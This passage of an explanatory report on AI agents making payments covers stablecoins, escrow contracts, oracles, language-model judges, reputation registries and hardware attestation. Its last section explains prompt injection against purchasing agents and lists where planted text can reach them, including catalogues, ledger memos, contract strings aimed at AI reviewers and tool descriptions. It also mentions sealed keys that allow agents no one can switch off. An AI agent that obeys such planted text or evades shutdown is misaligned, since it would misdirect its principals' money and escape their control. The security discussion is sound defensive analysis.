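Visa expects agents to use cards for larger purchases on a person's behalf and stablecoins for payments of under a dollar between programs. Visa is a card company and paid for the research, so it has an interest in that answer. Levine, who is less impressed by current volumes than most, works for a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency companies. Products are nevertheless moving towards the split that Visa describes. OpenZeppelin notes that Alchemy's AgentCard, launched in June 2026, pays by card unless the seller supports a stablecoin protocol.

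The parts maker's choice depends more on who the seller is and how often they trade than on whether the buyer is a program. A card still suits buying the whole file, but a ledger is better for trying 50 records at 20 cents each from a supplier without a merchant account. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe agent payments as still emerging and expect the outcome to depend on the design of institutions as well as on the technology.

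### Permissioned ledgers and tokenised deposits

Banks can also put deposits on a ledger. A tokenised deposit is a claim on a bank, like an ordinary account balance, but it is recorded as a token that smart contracts can hold and move. It would normally sit on a permissioned ledger, where the bank knows every account holder. According to Central Banking, the head of the BIS, Pablo Hernández de Cos, promoted tokenised deposits over stablecoins in a speech at Jackson Hole, together with tokenised reserves, the money that banks keep at the central bank.

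The parts maker might use such a ledger with the foundry that supplies its castings. Both firms would hold deposits there, and the agent would place an order by locking 40 dollars in a contract that pays when the foundry's system confirms shipment. Neither firm would have to buy USDC or ether, and the bank could help recover money sent to the wrong member. However, both firms would have to be customers of a participating bank. If they used different banks, the banks would also need a way to settle with each other, which tokenised reserves could provide.

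This route suits firms that already know each other, which have the least need for a ledger. It doesn't help with strangers such as the customs classifier. Suppose the agent places 5,000 orders a month with 20 regular suppliers, at 40 dollars an order. At 50 cents a transfer, paying for each order separately would cost 2,500 dollars. If every supplier sends one monthly invoice, the firm makes 20 transfers for 10 dollars and sees the goods before it pays. A shared ledger would need to offer some other benefit, such as automatic payment on shipment for a foundry that can't afford to wait until the end of the month.

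## Escrow, outside facts and proof that work was done

A contract that pays the foundry on shipment needs outside confirmation that the castings have left. The customs order is harder to verify, because a file of tariff codes can be good, bad or mostly right, while a shipment either happened or didn't. The parts maker doesn't want to pay 2,000 dollars before it has the file, and the supplier doesn't want to send the file before it has the money. The usual answer is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the seller meets a stated condition. A smart contract can hold the payment instead, but there must be a way to check whether the seller has met the condition.

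### What a contract can check for itself

Some trades need no outside report. Suppose the parts maker wants to swap 2,000 of another dollar stablecoin for a stranger's 2,000 USDC. Both approve a swap contract to collect their tokens, and a single transaction makes both transfers. A transaction on Ethereum takes effect completely or not at all, so if the stranger's account is 10 dollars short, the parts maker keeps its tokens. In this kind of trade, called an atomic exchange, neither side has to trust the other, because neither can end up with both amounts. It works only if both tokens are on the same ledger, so that one transaction can move both.

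Code can also check some kinds of work. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list. The result is right if it is in order and contains exactly the original items, and a contract can test that directly or check a mathematical proof of it.

Tariff codes have no such test. A contract could confirm that every row contains a valid code, but a file with the same valid code in all 10,000 rows would pass. A cryptographic fingerprint shows that the parts maker received the file the supplier submitted, but not that its codes are right. The parts maker could check the codes by comparing fingerprints only if it already had a correct file.

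### Escrow with an evaluator

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard escrow contract for jobs that agents give one another. They published it in February 2026, and in late November it was still a draft. It has three roles: the client pays, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether the work passes. For the customs order it would run like this:

1. **Creation.** The purchasing agent creates a job that names the supplier, an evaluator and a deadline, and describes the work.
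2. **Funding.** The two sides set the price, and the contract collects 2,000 USDC from the parts maker, which can no longer withdraw it alone.
3. **Delivery.** The supplier sends the file outside the ledger and submits its fingerprint to the contract.
4. **Acceptance.** If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the supplier, minus any platform fee.
5. **Refund.** If the evaluator rejects the file, all 2,000 dollars go back to the parts maker.
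6. **Timeout.** If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anybody can trigger the refund.

The evaluator may be a third party, another smart contract or the client itself. A parts maker that evaluates the work it ordered could reject a good file and still keep it, so a careful supplier would look up the evaluator's address before starting work.

The timeout rule determines who loses if the evaluator does nothing. Under ERC-8183, the supplier loses, even if it delivered a perfect file on the first day. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant argued that payment should instead go through unless somebody objects, because disputes should be rare. That would shift the risk to buyers who are slow to check. After the deadline, an approval still pays the supplier if nobody has claimed the refund, so the outcome can depend on whose transaction arrives first.

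In the draft's text, the client states the expected price when it funds the job, and the call fails if the price has changed. The sample code leaves out this check and lets the supplier set the price, so the supplier could raise it just before the parts maker's agent pays. If the agent has approved the escrow contract for exactly 2,000 dollars, an attempt to collect more would fail.

Critics on the forum objected that nothing in the design is specific to agents, and that card companies already hold payments in escrow. The criticism is fair, since the same code would work for transactions that don't involve agents. A developer who had run a similar system since December 2025 made the more useful point that most of the difficulty lies in building a reliable evaluator.

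Sun and colleagues tested how much depends on that role. They ran the sample escrow unchanged on a private ledger, with jobs that asked for the fingerprint of a document, so that code could tell right results from wrong ones. They compared three ways of deciding:

| Who decides | Wrong results paid | Right results paid |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Code that checks the result, when the evaluator starts it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
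| The same code, which the supplier can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The researchers chose conditions that would stress the escrow, so the counts show what it permits, not how often evaluators fail. The checking code stopped the wrong payments, but good suppliers still went unpaid until they could start the check themselves. That remedy works only for work that code can judge. Code can't judge the tariff codes, so the parts maker still has to trust whoever controls an address.

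### Getting facts onto the ledger

An evaluator is a small oracle, a service that reports outside facts to a smart contract. The oracle problem is that a contract acts on a false report just as it would on a true one. Xia and colleagues mention the lending service Moonwell, which lost $1.78 million because of a misconfigured oracle.

For simple facts such as prices, contracts commonly collect several reports and use the middle value. If three reporters give prices of $1.00, $1.01 and $7.00, the contract uses $1.01, and the odd report does no harm. The method still fails if most of the reports are wrong, whether because the reporters are dishonest or because they copy the same faulty source. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, point out that such feeds don't suit questions that need interpretation. Which tariff heading covers a shipment of brass fittings is often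 such a question.

Prediction markets have the most experience with such questions. People bet on events, and a contract pays the winners once an oracle has reported the result. Polymarket, one of the largest, uses an oracle called UMA. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), anyone who proposes an answer puts down a deposit, and others have between two hours and two days to dispute the answer. If nobody does, the contract accepts it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket and 1,604 disputes, or about 1 percent. More than half of the disputes that Liu and colleagues studied arose only because somebody had proposed an answer too early.

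For the customs order, the supplier would claim that its file meets the agreed standard, and the parts maker would have, say, two days to object. This costs almost nothing when the file is good. But it protects the parts maker only if its agent checks the file within those two days, and an agent that places thousands of orders may not.

Holders of UMA's token vote to settle disputed claims. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and the process takes two to four days. Voters who gave the wrong answer lose part of their stake, but the result of the vote alone determines which answer is wrong. If a group buys enough tokens to carry a false answer, the voters who answered truthfully lose part of their stake.

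In March 2025 a Polymarket market with about 7 million dollars in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Somebody proposed "Yes" when no qualifying agreement existed. Somebody else challenged the proposal, but the token holders' vote made "Yes" final. Liu and colleagues treat this as a security failure because anyone could have checked the public evidence, yet it didn't affect who got paid.

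A false result can be very profitable. Once it is clear that an event hasn't happened, the "Yes" tokens may sell for 2 cents. Somebody who buys a million of them for 20,000 dollars and then swings the vote collects a million dollars. Liu and colleagues derive how much the voters must have at stake to make this unprofitable. If an attacker could gain *g* and needs a share *a* of the votes, the total stake must be at least *g* ÷ *a*. With a gain of a million dollars and a simple majority, that is 2 million dollars. This only works if voters actually lose their stake for a false result, so the design adds a trusted reviewer above the vote. The reviewer can confiscate the stake of those who voted falsely and use it to compensate those who lost money, but doesn't reverse the payout.

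Voters also need to be paid for their time. In a simulation on past Polymarket disputes, Liu and colleagues found that rewards of up to about 120 dollars would attract enough voters for 99 percent of the markets their system accepted, or up to 20 dollars if the facts were cheap to check. At those rates, a jury would add 1 to 6 percent to the cost of a disputed 2,000-dollar order, but it could cost three times the price of a 40-dollar order.

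### Language models as judges

A language model can read a file and a set of terms for a few cents, so it is an obvious candidate for judging disputes too small for a jury. Sun and colleagues tested 14 models on 120 answers that people had already rated for helpfulness, of which 72 fell below the pass mark and 48 met it. The smallest of three related models, Qwen3.5 2B, approved 57 of the poor answers and withheld approval from 4 of the good ones. The largest, Qwen3.5 9B, approved 19 poor answers but withheld approval from 19 good ones. Used to release escrow payments, the stricter models in this family would pay fewer suppliers for poor work but leave more good suppliers unpaid.

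Sun and colleagues then fed the verdicts into the ERC-8183 escrow, which carried out every one. When the software could not read a score because of its formatting, the job stayed open until the deadline and the buyer got a refund. More forgiving software turned 91 of these refunds into 67 payments and 24 rejections, and 40 of the 67 payments were for poor answers.

Several models may not be much better than one. Committees of three, five and seven models that voted by majority typically approved 44 or 45 of the 72 poor answers, as did single models, partly because many of the models were lenient to begin with. Shared mistakes limit a committee in any case. If *n* judges make errors with correlation *r*, the average of their votes is only as reliable as that of

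*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under two.

Helpfulness is vaguer than a tariff heading, and many of these models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a leading model would probably do better on the customs file. In the forum discussion, a company that sells model-based evaluation reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 borderline ones. The company wrote the cases itself, and agreement is a weak measure of accuracy because the three models may have learned the same mistakes.

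### When a bond keeps a seller honest

The parts maker can discourage cheating without a perfect evaluator by requiring the supplier to put down a bond, which it loses if the evaluator rejects its work. Let *P* be the payment, *b* the bond, *c* the cost of doing the work properly, and *p* the chance that the evaluator catches a worthless file. Assume that producing a worthless file costs nothing and that the evaluator never rejects a good one.

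An honest supplier earns *P* − *c*. A cheat gets the payment with probability 1 − *p* and loses the bond with probability *p*, so on average it earns (1 − *p*)*P* − *pb*. Honesty pays if

*P* − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)*P* − *pb*

which simplifies to

*p*(*P* + *b*) ≥ *c*

If the payment is 2,000 dollars, doing the work costs 1,200 and cheating is detected 30 percent of the time, then *P* + *b* must be at least 1,200 ÷ 0.3 = 4,000 dollars, so the bond must be at least 2,000. With a 2,000-dollar bond, an honest supplier and a cheat both earn 800 dollars on average, whereas the cheat would average 1,400 without one.

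| Chance of catching a worthless file | Smallest bond |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 dollars |
| 20% | 4,000 dollars |
| 30% | 2,000 dollars |
| 50% | 400 dollars |
| 60% or more | None |

Better checking is often cheaper than a bigger bond. Suppose a customs broker checks 100 records picked at random and rejects the file if more than ten are wrong. A careful supplier with 3 percent errors would fail less than once in 1,000 files, and a careless one with 20 percent errors would pass less than once in 100. At a dollar a record the check costs 100 dollars, and a supplier facing those odds needs no bond. The broker has to pick the records after the file arrives, since otherwise the supplier could do those 100 properly and invent the rest. A file with exactly 10 percent errors would pass a little more than half the time, so neither side can predict the result for borderline work.

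EconoTimes' *Ethereum Service Plan Would Pair Escrow Payments With Human Review* (2026) describes a proposal, not yet built, in which a person judges disputed work and a contract pays accordingly. In its example, a customer puts 100 units in escrow for a repair and the technician posts a deposit of 20. If the repair costs the technician 60 units, the reviewer must catch at least half of all sham repairs under the proposal's formula, which divides the repair cost by the escrow and deposit combined (60 ÷ 120).

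The assumption that evaluators never reject good work matters a great deal. If they reject it with probability *f*, the condition becomes

(*p* − *f*)(*P* + *b*) ≥ *c*

Qwen3.5 9B rejected 53 of 72 poor answers and 19 of 48 good ones, so *p* is about 0.74 and *f* about 0.40. If it judged customs files equally well, the bond would have to be about 1,530 dollars. An honest supplier would then lose roughly 600 dollars on an average order, because it would forfeit both payment and bond four times in ten. No honest supplier would accept those terms. Raising the bond can make up for a judge that misses cheating, but it also increases what an honest supplier loses when the judge rejects good work.

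ERC-8183 doesn't require a deposit from the supplier or the evaluator, though an optional add-on contract could collect one. A deposit may be more important for the evaluator, whom the supplier could bribe. An evaluator who charges 20 dollars a job and expects 20 more jobs has 400 dollars of future income to lose, and a supplier with a worthless file could offer more than that out of a 2,000-dollar payment. If an evaluator loses its bond for 30 percent of false approvals, the bond would have to be about 6,700 dollars (2,000 ÷ 0.3) under a bribery formula derived by Sun and colleagues. Requiring three evaluators to approve would cut this to about 2,200 each. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that one party might also control both the supplier and the evaluator, or register many evaluators hoping a client picks one. In the *ERC-8183* forum discussion,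 a developer proposed assigning evaluators at random, weighted by their deposits, so that a client can't choose a friendly one.

### Can the contract be the court?

Xu makes a much larger claim for escrow of this type, writing that the contract serves "simultaneously as the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". The example is again the computation that a contract pays for when it receives a cryptographic proof. The argument needs four premises:

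- Nobody can sue an agent, so only code can enforce its promises.
- The parties can state in advance every condition that matters for payment.
- The supplier can prove to the contract that it has met those conditions.
- The parties have to trust only the code and the ledger, and no judge.

The first premise leaves out the firm behind the agent, which a court can reach. Under Xu's own liability proposal, the agent's human sponsor is the first to pay for damage, which presupposes a court that can order the sponsor to pay. The premise is stronger as a practical point about small sums. A supplier abroad that is owed 2,000 dollars would usually spend more than that on a lawsuit, so a cheap evaluator that is sometimes wrong may be its only way to get the dispute decided.

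It is hard to state every condition in advance. The customs order requires "the right tariff codes" but doesn't specify which year's tariff applies, what to do with a record that reads only "fittings", or what the parts maker owes for a file with 9,400 correct rows. A court can look at what is usual in the trade and award part of the price. ERC-8183 pays all or nothing, although the parties could soften this by splitting the order into ten jobs of 1,000 records.

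Prediction markets write their terms for strangers with money at stake, and those terms still have gaps. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications of the rules on Polymarket, most of them issued after the question had gone to the oracle and before anybody had proposed an answer. The clarifications affect fewer than 1 percent of Polymarket's 185,550 questions, so most terms are good enough, but the exceptions can be expensive. Dina's June 2026 article, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a market that required a "permanent" end to hostilities between the United States and Iran. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, and the token holders had to decide whether it counted. Nine of them controlled half the votes. More precise code would not have helped, because the disagreement was about what "permanent" meant.

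The parties can dispute facts as well as terms. The cryptographic proof in Xu's example shows that a particular computation took place, which is enough to show that a list has been sorted correctly. For tariff codes, it shows only that the agreed program ran, as the secure hardware in A402 does, not that the codes are correct. Xu concedes much of this in a later section on open problems, noting that existing oracles rely on data feeds run by people or on trusted third parties, and that these fail when one agent has to verify another's work. Until that problem is solved, the contract in Xu's example can judge only work whose correctness can be proved by computation.

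The parties to an escrow for the customs order still have to trust a judge, whether that is an evaluator, a jury of token holders or a language model, and each of these can be bribed or make mistakes. ERC-8183 offers no appeal, so a wrong verdict is final on the ledger. In the sample code, an administrator ranks above the evaluator and can replace the contract's code, or raise the fees until they take up the supplier's entire payment, even after the parts maker has funded the job.

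The contract carries out verdicts but doesn't reach them, so Xu's description of it as "the judge and the executioner" is only half right. It holds the money where neither side can take it and pays as soon as a verdict arrives. The parties have to find the judge themselves, agree on what happens if the judge gives no verdict, and decide who can overrule a bad decision. For this order, a customs broker who checks 100 records for 100 dollars is probably a better choice than a jury or a panel of models, provided the broker would lose more by taking a bribe than the supplier could offer.

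## Knowing the other side: identity, reputation and proof of what ran

A customs broker who checks 100 records can keep the parts maker from paying for a bad file. But the parts maker still loses time and the broker's fee whenever its agent picks a bad supplier, so the agent needs a way to judge unfamiliar suppliers before it orders. On a public ledger, the agent starts with only a supplier's address.

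### Four things called identity

People in this field use "identity" for at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Identity of | Usual evidence | What the purchasing agent learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | A signature | The same key signed this message and earlier ones | Who holds the key now |
| A running program | Signed evidence from hardware, or a mathematical proof | Which software produced the answer | Who runs it, and whether it is any good |
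| An operator | A domain name and its certificate | Who controls the service at that web address | Whether there is a firm behind the domain |
| A legal person | A company register, and a credential tied to it | Whom to invoice or sue | Whether the firm authorised this agent |

Each of the four can change while the others stay the same. A supplier can replace its model overnight and keep the same key. When a platform runs agents for thousands of customers, the operator may be a well-known company while the customer who owes the refund is a stranger.

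Agent Name Service provides evidence about who operates an agent. It joined the Linux Foundation in November 2026, according to 3BL's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service* (2026). Its draft specifications link an agent's name to a domain, a certificate and a public log (Agent Name Service, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*). The purchasing agent can then check that the program it is talking to belongs to the domain's holder. But anyone can rent a domain for a few dollars a year, so the holder may be as anonymous as the owner of a ledger address.

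### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is the best-known attempt to give agents a public record. It proposes three smart contracts, called registries, so that agents can find and choose one another without prior trust. Two of them went live on Ethereum in January 2026, although the proposal was still a draft in July, according to 0G Labs (2026), which runs its own ledger.

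Anyone can register an agent in the **identity registry** for the price of the network fee. The contract issues a numbered token and stores a link to a file, written by the token's owner, that gives the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where others can reach it. The contract lets only the owner, or somebody the owner has appointed, change the link. Nobody checks whether the file is true, and Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that the registry cannot guarantee that advertised abilities work or are harmless. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's past ratings go with it.

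In the **reputation registry**, any account except the agent's owner and appointed operators can post a rating. A rating is a number with two optional labels and an optional link to details, such as proof of payment. The reviewer can withdraw a rating but not erase it, and anybody can attach a reply. Unlike an earlier draft, the deployed contract doesn't limit scores to the range from 0 to 100 or let an agent choose who can rate it. A supplier therefore can't block ratings from unhappy customers, but people who never bought anything can rate it too.

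The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work. In Ethereum's text, the agent's owner asks a validator of its choice for a check, and the validator posts the result. The purchasing agent therefore has to judge whether the supplier's chosen validator is reliable. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, found no working copy of this registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base as of 13 May 2026. When 0G Labs put the registries on its own ledger in June, it deployed only the other two.

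### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on those three ledgers up to the same date.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
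| Reviewers who look coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

More than half of the agents on Ethereum have no file at all. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote all the ratings.

The researchers classed reviewers as coordinated if the accounts' first funds could be traced to a common source. That test could also catch unrelated customers of one exchange or wallet company, so the shares reported as coordinated may be too high. But other evidence supports the general picture. The largest groups moved from agent to agent and reused the same scores and labels, and only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had ever sent USDC by signed authorisation, the usual way to pay through x402.

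Newer figures are no better. In December 2026, *Where anyone was rated*, a live count by the data company ASPERN, showed that ten addresses had written 34 percent of 912,753 ratings. About 92 percent of rated agents had only one reviewer.

The registry provides little information about ownership either. Hodge points out that claims to own an agent are voluntary and unverified, and that most x402 participants make none. Hodge's strict test nevertheless accepted registration as one sign of an agent, which shows how little other evidence there is.

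### The price of a good rating

Suppose four customers have given the customs supplier an average of 80 out of 100, and it wants to show 90. If ratings stop at 100, it needs *k* fake ones at the maximum:

(4 × 80 + 100*k*) ÷ (4 + *k*) = 90

*k* = 4

At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues measured on Base, 0.27 cents a rating, this costs about a cent. The deployed contract has no such ceiling, so one rating of 130 would be enough:

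(320 + 130) ÷ 5 = 90

A rival can also lower an agent's average. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Honest reviews can also distort an average, because reviewers use different scales. Under the label "review", some score out of 5 and others out of 100, so a satisfied customer's 4 out of 5 can be counted as a 4 out of 100. A median, which price oracles use, would reduce the effect of extreme values, but fake ratings cost a fraction of a cent each, so a seller can afford enough to outnumber the real ones.

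ERC-8004 leaves the purchasing agent to guard against unreliable reviews. Its function for averaging ratings requires a list of the reviewers to count, so the agent has to know which reviewers to trust, and it has no better information about them than about the supplier.

Payments are harder to fake than ratings if a buyer counts only payments connected to its own dealings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates sellers this way. In a simplified version, the parts maker has paid a translation service 300 dollars. Another firm has paid the same translation service 50 dollars and the customs supplier 500. These payments form a path from the parts maker to the supplier, and the smallest payment on the path, 50 dollars, limits how much trust it adds. The rating combines the trust from all such paths.

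A thousand fake customers who pay the supplier in a circle add nothing to its rating, because none of them has dealt with anybody the parts maker pays. To create a path, a fake customer has to spend real money at the translation service. In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost 20 percent of the buyers' combined spending. Manipulation was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that compares buyers with similar habits. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar limit to payment authorisation, so adding fake accounts within their own cluster doesn't gain them more credit from honest agents.

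The 66 million payments in the Anduin data totaled 6.1 million dollars, or about 9 cents each, so it is unclear how well the method would guide a 2,000-dollar order. The method also cannot help a buyer with no payment history, and it gives a new but honest supplier no rating.

### Starting afresh

A supplier with a bad record can drop it by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that people can still cooperate under throwaway names if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a record.

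How long the dues have to last depends on what a cheat can take. Suppose the parts maker pays 2,000 dollars in advance and the work costs the supplier 1,200. An honest supplier makes 800 dollars. A supplier that sends nothing makes 2,000, which is 1,200 more, but then has to start again. If newcomers work at cost, it loses 800 dollars of profit on each order until customers trust it again:

1,200 ÷ 800 = 1.5

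Two orders at cost are enough to make the fraud unprofitable. But a good record attracts customers. If 50 of them prepay in the same week, the supplier gains 60,000 dollars by disappearing, and the dues would have to last more than 75 orders:

50 × 1,200 ÷ 800 = 75

In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model how a better record gives its holder more to lose and also more to steal. A rating can therefore be a poor guide when it is highest, especially if the supplier has suddenly taken on many prepaid orders. Escrow removes most of the temptation to steal. Gatta and colleagues also consider bonds, but point out that these can make honest work more expensive too.

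An honest newcomer with an excellent new customs classifier would also have to complete 75 orders without profit, because buyers can't tell a beginner from a cheat using a new name.

### Tying the agent to a firm

A supplier finds it harder to start afresh when its customers know which company it is. Banks have long had to identify their customers under "know your customer" rules, and the payments industry now uses "Know Your Agent" for schemes that connect a program to a verified person or firm. Gong notes that in regulated finance an agent cannot become a counterparty until account opening and anti-money-laundering checks are complete.

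Birch (2026) argues in *The Know-Your-Business Business* that such a check must establish that a legal entity exists, that a properly appointed person has authority to act for it, and that this person has authorised the agent to do the specific task within set limits. AP2's mandates cover the last requirement. Without the other two, Birch writes, the agent's credential is properly signed but identifies nobody.

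Banks check the first two links partly by hand. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a lender that looks up a company in the state register, finds its managers, and contacts them to confirm their authority, perhaps by phone or with notarised documents. Two programs that interact online need a credential that software can check.

A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a code that refers to a company's name, address and owners in a global register. The verifiable LEI is a cryptographic credential that a company can use to prove who it is and who holds which role in it. However, Birch counts just over three million LEIs against the more than 625 million businesses in one commercial database, or about one in 200. Companies mostly get an LEI because a regulation requires it, so a small customs classification firm probably has none.

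The live trials involve firms that already know each other. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two. In one, the billing company Billtrust uses a Visa protocol to recognise an agent before the agent pays an approved invoice through another company, BILL. In the other, an agent of the South Korean card company Hyundai Card asked J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit for currency trades. The bank's agent checked each request against a signed mandate, then carried it out, refused it or passed it to a person. Neither trial let an agent choose a supplier. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa have also begun work on a common framework so that each can recognise agents across the others' networks.

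These schemes reduce the participants' privacy. Once a supplier knows that an address on a public ledger belongs to the parts maker, it can see every payment that address has made, including those to the supplier's competitors. Using a separate address for each supplier would help, but the parts maker would have to fund the addresses without linking them on the ledger.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a credential in which a trusted issuer signs several facts about the holder, who can then prove one of them, such as having passed an identity check, without revealing the rest. A Chinese scheme described in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) splits the records linking agents to people between two bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person a reference number belongs to, and a second body knows which agents belong to that number. The counterparty learns only that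 a verified person stands behind the agent. The two bodies have to combine their records to identify that person.

The Chinese scheme is voluntary. It verifies each person once, and the person then links each new agent to that check. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that this protects less against straw men (people who lend their identity to somebody else's agents) than a separate check for every agent would.

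Identity checks also make the market less open, since a student with a good classifier may have no company to verify. Whoever runs the scheme decides which documents count and which agents to approve. A firm can limit the checks to larger orders. For example, it might buy a 20-cent test record from anyone but ask for a verified company before committing 2,000 dollars.

Some agents will arrive without any credentials. In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) recommends limiting what any caller can do, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation before important steps, and a way to undo them. Those limits still work when the identity check fails or a thief has taken over a verified agent.

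### Proving which software ran

A verified company can still promise a leading model and use a cheap one. Three methods let the supplier show which program it ran.

**Hardware attestation** relies on a chip that runs programs in a sealed area. When a program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of its code and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The purchasing agent sends a fresh random number, which the chip includes in the signed statement so that the supplier can't reuse an old statement. The agent compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. The program can also create its own payment key inside the sealed area, which ties the key to the software. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that even the person who deployed the program cannot extract such a key, which also makes it possible to create agents that no one can switch off.

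This is the cheapest of the three methods because the program runs only once, though on somewhat more expensive machines, such as those the A402 payment system uses. The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key, since a thief could use it to vouch for any program. The evidence also covers only what happens inside the sealed area. If the supplier's program sends each record to a language model at another company, the chip can show that the program passed on the reply, but not which model wrote it.

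**Proofs of inference** replace the chip maker with mathematics. Inference, the process of getting an answer from a trained model, consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers (matrices). There are ways to check such a multiplication without repeating it. Suppose the supplier claims that A × B = C, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The checker picks two numbers at random, say 1 and 10, and multiplies them first by B and then by A:

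B × (1, 10) = (65, 87)

A × (65, 87) = (239, 543)

C × (1, 10) is also (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the supplier had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion small multiplications and the check takes three million. Proof systems for models use more elaborate checks of this type that cover the whole calculation and a fingerprint of the model. They can also keep the model secret.

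Checking such a proof takes little computing, but producing it takes far more than running the model. Xia and colleagues note that current proof systems can't yet handle even a mid-sized language model, and leading models are much larger. Even at 15 minutes a proof, the customs file would take one machine 104 days. A small model built only for tariff codes would be a better candidate. The buyer no longer has to trust a chip maker, but must trust the proof software and whoever published the model's fingerprint.

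**Re-running the computation** needs no proof unless somebody objects. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a project called AgentChain describes a version in which the supplier puts down a bond and posts its result. Anyone who has repeated the work can challenge the result within a set period. The two sides then split the computation into eight stretches, find the first on which they disagree, and split that one again. Eleven rounds are enough to narrow four billion steps to one, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. A contract checks that single step, and the loser forfeits its bond.

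If nobody cheats, the cost is the waiting time plus whatever the watchers spend. At 12 cents of computing a record, repeating the whole customs order would cost 1,200 dollars. Repeating 500 records picked at random would cost 60, and would miss a supplier who had used a cheaper model on 100 records less than 1 percent of the time:

0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6%

That assumes an honest repeat gives the same answer, but language models often give different answers to the same input. Some of the variation is deliberate randomness, which the two sides can fix in advance. The rest comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Chips add long lists in different orders, and a tiny difference can change which tariff heading a model picks. Both sides therefore need the same software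 and compatible hardware, or a rule that fixes the order and the rounding.

The buyer also relies on at least one honest watcher with a reason to keep checking. Watchers need a copy of the model and the records, so the parts maker would have to show strangers what it imports.

### The right model and the wrong code

None of these methods shows that a tariff code is correct. Suppose the supplier tested its model on records with known codes and the model got 97 percent right. Attestation can establish that the same model produced the parts maker's file, which makes the test result more useful. If the firm's records resemble the test records, about 300 of its 10,000 codes will still be wrong, and each will come with valid evidence. More codes will be wrong if many of the firm's records contain only the word "fittings".

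For this order, the broker's sample of 100 records is therefore the more useful check, because it measures the errors directly, whatever software the supplier used. But if somebody has reviewed the program's code and found that it keeps no copy of the customs records, the hardware's attestation can show that the reviewed version is the one handling them, which the sample cannot.

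## Agents deceived by what they read

Hardware can verify that a supplier runs the program it promised, and the parts maker could check its own purchasing agent the same way. But an agent that runs exactly as built can still act on false information. The purchasing agent has to read the supplier's catalogue, offers and messages, and a dishonest supplier can put false statements in any of them.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on in the same form. Before each step, the software around the model joins the developer's rules, the manager's request, earlier messages and the web page the agent has just fetched into one long text, and the model works out what should come next. An ordinary payment program keeps the payee and the note in separate fields, so nothing in the note can change the payee, but a model has no such fields.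 Developers mark outside text and train models to distrust it, but the markers are also text, and no code forces the model to respect them.

### Where a paying agent meets hostile text

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* lists many of the places where planted text can reach an agent that handles money. The purchasing agent would meet most of them:

- Web pages and catalogues, including the page on which it found the supplier.
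- Names and notes on the ledger. Anybody can name a token or attach a memo to a payment, and an agent that looks up an account's history reads both.
- Contract code. *The Deception Delta* (2026) tested models on contracts containing misleading strings and instructions aimed at AI reviewers, and notes that real fraudulent contracts use such tricks.
- Messages from other agents, such as the supplier's offer or a status report.
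- Tools. The model reads a description of each tool to learn how to use it, and whoever wrote the tool wrote the description.
- Its own memory, if any of the above has found its way in.

### Grok and Bankr

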